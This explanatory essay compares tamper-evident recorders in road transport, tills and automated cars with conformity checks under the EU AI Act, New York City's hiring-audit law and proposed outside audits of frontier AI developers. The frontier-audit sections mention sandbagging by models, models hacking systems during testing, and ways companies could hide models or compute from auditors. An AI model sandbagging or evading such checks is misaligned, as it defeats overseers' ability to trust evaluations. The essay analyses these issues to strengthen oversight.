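European road-transport law has relied on protected recorders for decades. A tachograph records how long a lorry driver drives and rests, so that inspectors can enforce limits such as nine hours of driving a day. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the law requires tachographs in goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes and vehicles for more than nine people, with exceptions. Since 1 July 2026 it has also required them in vans over 2.5 tonnes that carry goods across borders.

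Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) lists what a digital tachograph records:

- distance and speed
- time
- position at certain points
- the driver's identity and activity
- calibration and repair data, including which workshop did the work
- events and faults

The current version also records border crossings and where the vehicle loads and unloads, according to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024).

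The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) requires security certificates for four tachograph components: the unit in the cab, the driver's smart card, the motion sensor and any external satellite receiver. The certificates follow Common Criteria, an international scheme in which a laboratory tests a product against published security requirements and a public body confirms the result. The sec-certs database includes, for example, a Continental tachograph that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified in 2023. Its evaluation included the scheme's most demanding level of vulnerability testing, which assumes a highly capable attacker. Approved workshops install tachographs and inspect them, with inspections normally every two years.

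Inspectors may read the data at any time, and the haulier may read them to meet its own legal duties. Newer devices also radio roadside inspectors a short list of warning signs, such as the latest attempted security breach, power interruptions and conflicts between motion signals. Inspectors use these warnings to choose which lorries to stop, according to the European Labour Authority, an EU agency.

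Offence figures show that certified hardware has not ended fraud. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) counted about 3.03 million offences against the driving-time rules in 2021 and 2022. Some 12 percent (roughly 360,000) concerned the recording equipment, up from 9 percent of 2.25 million (roughly 200,000) in the previous two years. Fraud may not have risen by as much, because the category mixes innocent faults with misuse and deliberate manipulation, and inspectors checked more company premises than before, where they find more offences per day checked. The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026) reported that, after a roadside inspection in November 2026, Spanish police arrested two lorry drivers on suspicion of falsifying records.

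Much tachograph fraud affects what gets recorded rather than altering the record afterwards. Tachograph offences found during a European inspection week included manipulation, driving without a driver card and calibration problems, according to trans.info. A missing card or a wrong calibration makes the record incomplete or false from the start, and signing the record doesn't fix that. Regulators have therefore added independent sources, such as satellite positions, to compare with the motion sensor's data.

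The other weak point is inspection. Inspectors checked 4.7 percent of drivers' working days in 2021 and 2022. Compared with the previous period, the number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and the number of devices for reading them from 13,031 to 8,336. A tamper-evident log of CV scores would depend just as much on an authority with enough people to read it.

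### Security modules in German cash registers

Germany uses protected records against tax evasion, in particular against software that deleted sales from a till's records after the customer had left. Since 2020 its tax code has required electronic tills to use a certified technical security device, which consists of a security module, storage and a standard digital interface. The German finance ministry's (BMF) guidance, *AEAO zu § 146a* (2023), also covers taximeters from 2024.

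The till's record of each transaction contains the start and end times, a running number, the type and content of the transaction, the method of payment, serial numbers, and a check value, which is a digital signature over the data. A Bundestag paper with amendments to the ordinance adds the signature counter to this list. Under the amendments, the security module sets the times, the transaction number, the check values and the counter, and the till's software supplies the rest.

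The start time matters because the module opens a transaction when the sale begins, so even an order that a waiter enters and then cancels leaves a numbered record. A module could likewise sign each CV when it reaches a CV screener, before anyone knows the score. The vendor then couldn't later remove embarrassing cases without leaving a gap in the numbering.

The Federal Office for Information Security, which shares the initials BSI with the British standards body, writes the technical requirements. A recognised laboratory tests each product against them, and the office issues the certificate. For example, BSI (2023) certified a USB module from Swissbit until June 2031.

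Tax officers can demand the data in an audit or an unannounced visit. The ordinance that Germany notified to the European Commission prescribes one structure and one set of field names for the export, whatever software the till runs. Shops must normally give customers a receipt that carries the check value, so an officer can buy a coffee, keep the receipt and look for the sale in the export a month later. An AI authority could run the same test by submitting an invented CV and later looking for it in the system's records.

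The module can't record a sale that nobody enters. When Germany introduced the modules, its law did not require traders to have an electronic till, so a shop could lawfully use an open cash drawer and keep manual records. A certificate is therefore evidence about the module, but little evidence about cash that never passes through it. Good figures on how much evasion has survived are hard to find.

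### Recorders for automated driving

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate a car. The driver may do something else while the system is driving but must be ready to take over. The car must have a data storage system for automated driving, mainly to establish whether the driver or the lane-keeping system was in control. Of the three regimes, this is the closest to the AI Act's concerns because its records include human overrides.

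The recorder logs each time the system switches on or off, and the reason for switching off, such as the driver taking the wheel or braking. It also logs requests that the driver take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe failures. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within a second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version in use at that moment. Article 12 does not require such specific records from a system that screens CVs.

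A technical service assesses the recorder before national authorities approve it as part of the vehicle type. The car must also meet a separate UN regulation on cybersecurity. The data must survive a serious crash and be readable through the car's standard diagnostic port. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest.

National law governs who may read the data. In Germany, the authorities can demand it, and the car's owner must arrange for accident victims to get it if they need it for a claim. German law limits storage of the data to six months, or three years after an accident.

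The regulation's rule on alteration is about as general as Article 12 is on traceability. It requires adequate protection against manipulation, such as an anti-tampering design, but does not require carmakers to use a hash chain or deposit the records with an outside party. The carmaker designs the recorder, although it may be liable for a crash that happened while its system was driving. Carmakers have sold few cars with such systems, so there is little experience of fraud or failure and no statistics comparable to those for tachographs. The record can show that the system was steering when the car hit a cyclist, but not whether the cameras detected her. To find that out, an investigator needs other data, which the carmaker may hold.

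## How high-risk systems are checked before and after sale

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, but for most listed uses, including CV screening, the provider carries it out itself. By contrast, a technical service has to examine a car's data recorder before the car goes on sale.

### Two routes to the market

The lighter of the two procedures in Article 43 is internal control, set out in Annex VI. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and that the technical documentation describes a system that meets the requirements. It also checks that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs the declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking (the provider's sign that a product complies with EU rules) and enters the system in an EU database.

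The more demanding procedure, in Annex VII, involves a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national authority. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can also look at the training and test data and run its own tests. If all other ways of checking compliance are insufficient, it can ask for the trained model, including its parameters. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, then carries out periodic audits and reviews later changes.

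Annex III lists eight areas of high-risk use. For seven of them, including employment, Article 43 prescribes internal control, without a notified body. In the remaining area, biometrics, a vendor of face-recognition software may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, to show that it meets the requirements. The standards for logging and human oversight don't exist yet, so such a vendor would need a notified body today. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the procedure that already applies to the product, which often involves an outside assessor.

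The CV vendor can therefore declare its own screener compliant and put it on the market. The legislature limited the role of professional certifiers "at least in an initial phase" because, according to the recitals, they had little experience with AI outside product safety. The Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas. Self-assessment also has a long record in EU product law, where many toymakers use it. But a screener's errors are harder to spot than a toy's missing wheel, because an employer who sees a score of 41 can't tell that it should have been 63.

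If the provider substantially modifies the system, it must repeat the assessment. Planned changes don't count as substantial, so providers have an incentive to describe future changes broadly.

### The quality management system and the ISO certificate

Both procedures depend on the provider's quality management system, the written policies and procedures for organising its work. Article 17 lists what the system must cover. According to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post from late 2025, this includes design controls, testing before and after development, data management, post-market monitoring, incident reporting, record-keeping and the responsibilities of managers and staff. A small provider may do all this on a smaller scale, but it must still reach the level of protection the Act requires.

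CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, the October 2025 draft of the standard for Article 17 of the AI Act, uses "quality" to mean compliance with the Act. In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality includes what customers expect. If a CV screener's log loses a tenth of the applications, the vendor has a quality problem in the draft's sense, even if the screener saves employers 30 hours a week and they are happy with it.

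The post by adamleonsmith reports that in May 2024 the Commission's AI Office found ISO/IEC 42001 not fully aligned with the Act, so the European committee wrote its own standard. The draft of that standard is superficially similar to ISO/IEC 42001 and has an annex that maps one to the other. One difference is that a European standard supporting the Act can't let the provider justify leaving out a control, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, because the law has already fixed the requirements.

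Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 works as it does for other management system standards. Auditors from a certification body first read the company's documents, then visit to see whether staff follow them. They return about once a year and renew the certificate every three years. They review the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments, the list of chosen controls, the internal audits and how managers responded to the results. They also interview staff and check a sample of records. The company defines the scope, so a certificate may cover one product line but not another.

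Suppose both kinds of auditor look at the version of the CV screener that the vendor retrained in May. The ISO auditor asks whether the vendor has a procedure for changing models and whether it followed that procedure in May. An auditor working from EN 18286 must ask the same questions, and also whether the vendor checked if the change was a substantial modification. Neither auditor necessarily runs any CVs through the model, although both would expect to find test results.

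The draft's definition of an audit requires a "systematic and independent process", but it allows an organisation to carry out an internal audit itself. Under internal control, the person who checks the CV vendor against EN 18286 may therefore be the vendor's own employee. Meeting the European standard gives a presumption that the vendor complies with the law, but for most listed uses it does not require an outside auditor. The ISO certificate comes from an outside auditor but gives no such presumption, so a cautious employer might reasonably ask a vendor for both.

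### An industry catalogue of controls

Neither standard specifies in much detail which files an auditor should open. Industry catalogues are meant to be more specific. One is the AI Controls Matrix, a voluntary catalogue from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The association's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives auditors steps for checking companies that develop, train and distribute AI models, which might include a CV vendor that trains its own model.

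One control requires an independent assessment at least once a year. The auditor should confirm that the assessment covered the training environment, the data pipelines and the servers on which the model runs, and should check whether the company fixed problems found earlier. Under the guidelines, auditors may use existing reports as evidence, including an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. This saves money, but an audit that relies partly on an earlier one may miss the same problems.

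The guidance on secure development is better because the auditor starts with a complete inventory of the models that the company developed or changed during the period, and compares it with the training job logs, code repositories and deployment systems. The auditor then chooses a sample and checks that each model in it went through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail), a privacy evaluation and a bias assessment before release. If the CV vendor's inventory lists four models and the training logs show five, the auditor knows to ask about the missing model.

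The catalogue does not specify what result a bias assessment should have, and the AI Act sets no numerical threshold, so the criterion for a CV screener has to come from discrimination law or the employer's own policy.

### What authorities can demand after sale

Most high-risk systems can be sold without an outside check, so checks after sale matter a great deal. Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check products already on the market. Under Article 21, a provider that receives a reasoned request from an authority must supply all the information and documents needed to show that its system complies. It must also give access to any automatic logs it controls. The Act doesn't specify how strong the reasons for a request must be.

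If the employer controls the log, the authority can seek it from the employer, because Article 74 also applies the EU's general market surveillance powers to deployers. Those powers are wider than the AI Act's own text suggests, and they allow authorities to make unannounced inspections and obtain product samples under a false identity. For AI systems, authorities may do both remotely, which presumably covers submitting invented CVs to a live recruitment page without warning the vendor.

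Article 74 also gives authorities full access to the documentation and to the data sets the provider used for training, validation and testing, where relevant and only as far as their tasks require. They can access the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies and have already exhausted the tests and checks they can do with the data and documents, or found them insufficient.

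Testing a system before reading its source code suits machine learning rather well. An authority that suspects age discrimination would learn more from testing the system on 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the date of birth than from reading the vendor's code, because the model's behaviour comes mostly from parameters learned in training. Article 74 does not mention those parameters, although Annex VII lets a notified body see them as a last resort. No notified body examines a CV screener, so an authority that wanted the parameters would have to rely on its general power to demand technical information and embedded software. A vendor might well contest that use of the power.

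Authorities also depend on providers to report serious incidents involving their own systems. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, these include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights rules, and serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 requires providers to report an incident once they establish that their system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and generally within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must notify the authority before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, a vendor that discovers its model marks down older applicants can't retrain it before reporting the problem.

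The time limits for reporting work best for events that people notice, such as a crash or a power cut. Discrimination by a CV screener is harder to notice, and a provider that never compares scores by age may never learn that it has anything to report. The duty to monitor a system after sale should prevent this, but the provider writes the monitoring plan and could leave out that comparison.

When a provider has reason to think that its system does not comply, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, and to inform distributors and deployers. Withdrawal stops a product that is still in the supply chain from reaching buyers. A recall is meant to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it. For hosted software, a recall is technically easy, since the vendor can switch the screener off for every employer in a few minutes.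 But applicants whom the May model rejected stay rejected unless employers reconsider them, which Article 20 does not require. If the provider does nothing, the authority can itself order corrective action, withdrawal or recall. Providers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

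### What a sample can reveal

An authority that has obtained six months of logs from the CV vendor can't read all 9.15 million entries, so it has to take a sample. If a fraction p of the records is faulty, the chance that one randomly chosen record is sound is 1 − p. The chance that n records are all sound is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one faulty record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

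If 1 percent of records are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one faulty record, and a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance. The table shows how the sample has to grow as faults become rarer.

| Share of records that are faulty | Faulty records among 9.15 million | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 915,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 91,500 | 299 |
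| 0.1% | 9,150 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 915 | 29,956 |

The number of records needed is roughly 3 divided by p, the fault rate to be detected. The size of the log hardly matters, so 300 records are about as informative for 9.15 million entries as for 50,000, which helps an authority with a small staff. But finding no faults in 300 records shows only that the fault rate is probably below 1 percent, and the log of 9.15 million could still contain tens of thousands of faulty entries.

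The formula applies only if the auditor picks records at random from the whole period and can recognise a faulty one. It does not apply if the vendor supplies "a representative selection", or if the sample comes only from June and the fault occurred in March.

Sampling also assumes that the log is complete, which no sample from it can establish. If 800 of a day's 50,000 applications are missing from the log and all the faulty decisions are among them, the auditor would find nothing even if she read every entry. Those 800 are 1.6 percent of the total, so a sample of 300 from a complete log would normally include some of them. The auditor therefore has to compare the inventory with other records, a step in the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, before sampling.

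Unfair treatment is harder to sample for than faulty records, because it may not show in any single entry, such as a score of 41 for one 58-year-old. The auditor has to compare groups, which takes more data. If the screener passes 20 percent of younger applicants and 16 percent of older ones, she needs roughly 1,450 applicants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. She also needs to know who belongs to which group, and the example log entry earlier has no field for age, sex or ethnicity.

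### New York City's audit law

New York City already requires outside audits of hiring tools under Local Law 144. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

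Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a closer look is needed. Employers must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum, so a tool with a ratio of 0.5 can still comply.

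*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an attempt to measure how many employers followed the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents as a job applicant might. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed employers to ask about anything the search had missed. Most of the 391 employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

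| Employers | Number | Published an audit report | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. These figures don't show that about 95 percent of employers broke the law, because the law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, weighs more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions such as a human's. Two employers can use the same CV screener with the same cut-off, and only one of them may need an audit, depending on how each describes its internal process. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether an employer broke the law or was outside its scope, a problem the researchers call "null compliance".

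They list several other reasons why a report might be missing. The employer may use no such tool, may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have published the report somewhere hard to find. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages when searching for one. Or it may have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

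The published results suggest that some employers withheld unfavorable audits. Of 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began. This doesn't prove selective publication, but employers had an incentive for it. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help a plaintiff in a much larger discrimination case.

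Metaxa and co-authors (2025) later gathered every public audit under the law that they knew of up to early November 2024, rather than sampling employers, and found 116. They reported great difficulty finding the documents and extracting information from them. The city keeps no central register, so each employer publishes its report wherever it likes.

Weak enforcement is the other main explanation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had examined the audits of 32 companies that had made some effort, in that they had published one, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same 32 companies.

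The department relied on complaints, but few reached it. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an article from a consultancy that works on such audits, that 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline were misdirected. One caller was told to complain to the employer in question. They also report that the department could have looked for violations on its own initiative but rarely did. *Null Compliance* had described the law as giving the department no such power, so even specialists interpret its powers differently.

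The department's commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that it hadn't received many complaints, which is weak evidence of compliance if three in four test calls never reached the department.

The department accepted ten of the review's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly and consult the city's technology office. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to investigate why complaints are so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or look fully into the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

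The department has since gained a new commissioner, more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale. The commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The alert names algorithmic decision-making as an area of scrutiny and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

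The AI Act avoids some of New York's problems. It names CV-sorting software as a high-risk use, puts the main duties on the vendor, and requires the vendor to register the product centrally. A vendor can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, and scoring applicants almost certainly counts as profiling. The Act does not require an outside audit, as New York does, so a European authority would start with the vendor's own documents. The New York department has at least promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. An official who watches a recruiter work through a list of scored applicants can see how much weight the recruiter gives the score, which published ratios and vendor documentation don't show.

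## Outside audits of the developers of the most capable models

The CV vendor may buy access to a language model from a large AI developer instead of training its own. Its screener then inherits that model's faults, and the vendor has no practical way to look for most of them. An auditor under New York's law knows what a hiring tool is for and which numbers to compare. A general-purpose model is harder to audit because it has no fixed purpose, and the same model that scores CVs may also write software for a power company.

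Auditors of these developers check what the company claims about its own safety. It may claim that it tested a model for help with biological weapons before release, that its filters block such requests, and that thieves can't copy the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders use non-public information to verify such claims, and also judge the company against its own policies, the applicable rules and good industry practice. The paper defines "frontier" AI as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best.

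They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead people about the developer. The company may run a riskier version internally, with wider permissions than the public product. It may change a filter or connect a new tool the week after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes one step in a longer automated task. The company may also secure its training servers poorly even if its public service is well protected, and a thief who copies the weights can then run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

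### What the law requires in Europe, California and New York

On paper, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest. Developers sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Signatories promise to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate these models, in addition to running their own tests.

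The Code lets a signatory skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one it has already assessed. The second is when it looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The first exception avoids repeating work for minor updates, but the developer makes the comparison itself. The second is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, though a developer that offers poor terms will find fewer of them.

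Breaking the Code is not in itself illegal, but the European Commission enforces the duties in the Act that the Code is meant to satisfy. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. These powers resemble those of a notified body examining a high-risk system, except that developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

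California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require an audit. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could apparently comply by saying so. But the law also requires developers to follow the framework they publish, so California may be able to enforce a promise of an audit if the framework contains one. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

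New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in early 2026 to follow California's law closely, so it also relies on published frameworks instead of mandatory audits. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

| Instrument | Does it require an outside check? | Who can enforce it? |
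|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories, with two exceptions | The European Commission, through the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | No, but developers must disclose how they use outsiders | The attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | The attorney general, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| White House Accord | Yes | Nobody directly |

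### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, are not among the six. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news-agency report that quotes much of the document, gives its heading as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The document calls for four layers of controls and audits:

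1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
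4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the passage about hacking follows incidents during model testing that three of the signatories disclosed.

Large companies organise their financial controls in much the same way. One advantage is that the board hears from the auditor directly, so a manager can't quietly drop a bad finding. The weakness is that the auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a control is a weekly scan of 1 percent of a model's activity, it operates as intended as long as the scan runs every week. The Accord doesn't require the auditor to ask whether 1 percent is enough.

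The Accord set no deadlines, but the White House announced some on 3 December after meeting with the companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, drawing on Reuters. The list of companies has SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX now owns. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

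Under this timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit against. The auditor could spend January helping to write them, but would then be judging its own work. Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the announcement also sets no date by which the auditors must finish.

The commitments remain voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the Accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. A signatory that skipped its audit would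 risk embarrassment more than punishment, but one that falsely told customers it had passed would be in more danger, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims even about voluntary promises.

### Four levels of assurance

The Accord also doesn't specify how deep an audit must go. One auditor might spend three weeks typing prompts into a model and another a year inside the company, and both could report finding no serious problems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such reports apart.

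| Level | Typical length | Access | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, plus some internal information | The auditor found no glaring problems in that system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Internal safety documents, samples of logs and training data, computing records, staff interviews | The company did what it claims in the areas sampled |
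| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models including their weights, continuous monitoring, any decision or process | Most kinds of concealment are unlikely |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Even a determined and well-funded company would struggle to cheat |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities and interviews a few key people about who is responsible for what. It might typically conclude that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. It would probably notice if the model readily produced working attack code, but could miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, or a second model that the company didn't mention.

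An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It reruns a sample of the company's tests to check the reported results, and compares release checklists with what staff say happened. It looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly in a test. It can also build a statistical signature of the model it examined and check that the model serving customers has the same signature. These checks can expose careless work and selective reporting of favorable results, but they can't rule out a planned deception or problems in areas the auditor didn't sample.

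AAL-3 is meant to catch most such deception, partly through compute accounting, which tracks what the company's chips were used for. The following figures are invented. A developer has 100,000 chips, and its records explain 92 percent of their working time over 90 days. The missing 8 percent is equivalent to 8,000 chips running throughout. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the unexplained work comes to

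8,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations

That is two and a half times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A gap that looks like sloppy bookkeeping could therefore hide the training of a very capable model. Idle or broken chips could also explain the gap, so the auditor would need the right to investigate.

This method works only if the records of chip use are accurate. An AAL-3 auditor still assumes that nobody has compromised the monitoring equipment or the supply of chips, but an AAL-4 auditor does not. At AAL-4, several audit teams that share no tools or staff would check the company separately, arrive at its data centers with little notice, and take some chips apart to look for tampering. Remote attestation would prove which software the hardware was running. The company might also pay rewards to employees who reveal unrecorded computing. Brundage and colleagues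 compare AAL-4 with the verification of arms-control treaties, and think it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

They consider AAL-4 infeasible today. In January 2026 they roughly estimated that, if serious investment began soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Compute accounting is still technically hard. AAL-4 also requires open-source record-keeping software that experts have mathematically proved correct and that works across a company's entire infrastructure. Existing trials are far smaller. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried using protected areas of Nvidia chips to keep the model secret from the evaluator and the tests secret from the developer, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. There are also few qualified auditors, which makes it hard to assemble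 several fully separate teams. Governments would probably also have to give access to classified information and enforce the results.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 would cost $1 million or more. They think AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. By comparison, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors on the day it signed the Accord, according to Basu.

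Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors agreed on methods. An AAL-1 audit would presumably be enough for the Accord's third layer, but it mostly covers one system, while the first and second layers concern the whole company.

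The levels measure how much a reader can trust an auditor's conclusion, not how strict the criteria were. An AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a company had followed a policy, even if that policy was weak.

### Who pays and who sets the criteria

The company usually chooses and pays its own auditor. Even if the contract makes the fee independent of the result, an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, and for AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. The Accord's signatories are to hire auditors under the usual arrangement by the same date.

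Other professions limit how much an auditor may earn from one client, typically to 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's total fees. With so few frontier developers, that limit is difficult to meet. A specialist firm that audited all six signatories of the Accord for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get 16.7 percent of its income from each, which is over the limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI auditors, or that they take other kinds of work as well. Large accounting firms would easily stay under the limit, but they have less experience in testing models for dangerous abilities.

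Many of the people who understand these models used to work for the developers and still own shares in them, which is another conflict of interest. Under the proposal, a lead auditor could hold no direct stake in the audited company, but other team members could if they disclosed it. Former employees would normally have to wait before auditing their old company, though they could serve sooner as specialists on a narrow question. These exceptions allow for the shortage of experts, but they leave readers of an audit to judge how much a disclosed stake matters.

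The criteria for these audits are less settled than the arrangements for paying auditors. Financial auditors apply accounting standards that their clients didn't write. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no generally accepted equivalent, and want auditors to choose their own tests and measures instead of approving the company's. This protects auditors' independence but makes companies harder to compare. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board the United States set up to oversee accountants after the energy company Enron collapsed. This body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation for bad work.

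Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity, has made similar objections to the Accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the Accord but objects that it doesn't specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. In one of her examples, a firm reviews controls it helped to design. In another, an auditor accepts a narrow scope, and customers take its favorable report as approval of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and independent review of the auditors' work.

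Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so rules that favor accredited firms would bring it business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from another audit firm, A-LIGN, acknowledges a similar interest and argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities have interests too, and several co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing* work for such organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. These interests don't make the objection wrong, since the gap is visible in the Accord's own wording and buyers of AI would want it closed as much as sellers of audits would. The commercial interest is a better reason for caution about the remedy, because strict accreditation could exclude small technical groups that know the most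 about model behavior. Desai herself writes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each lack some of the needed expertise.

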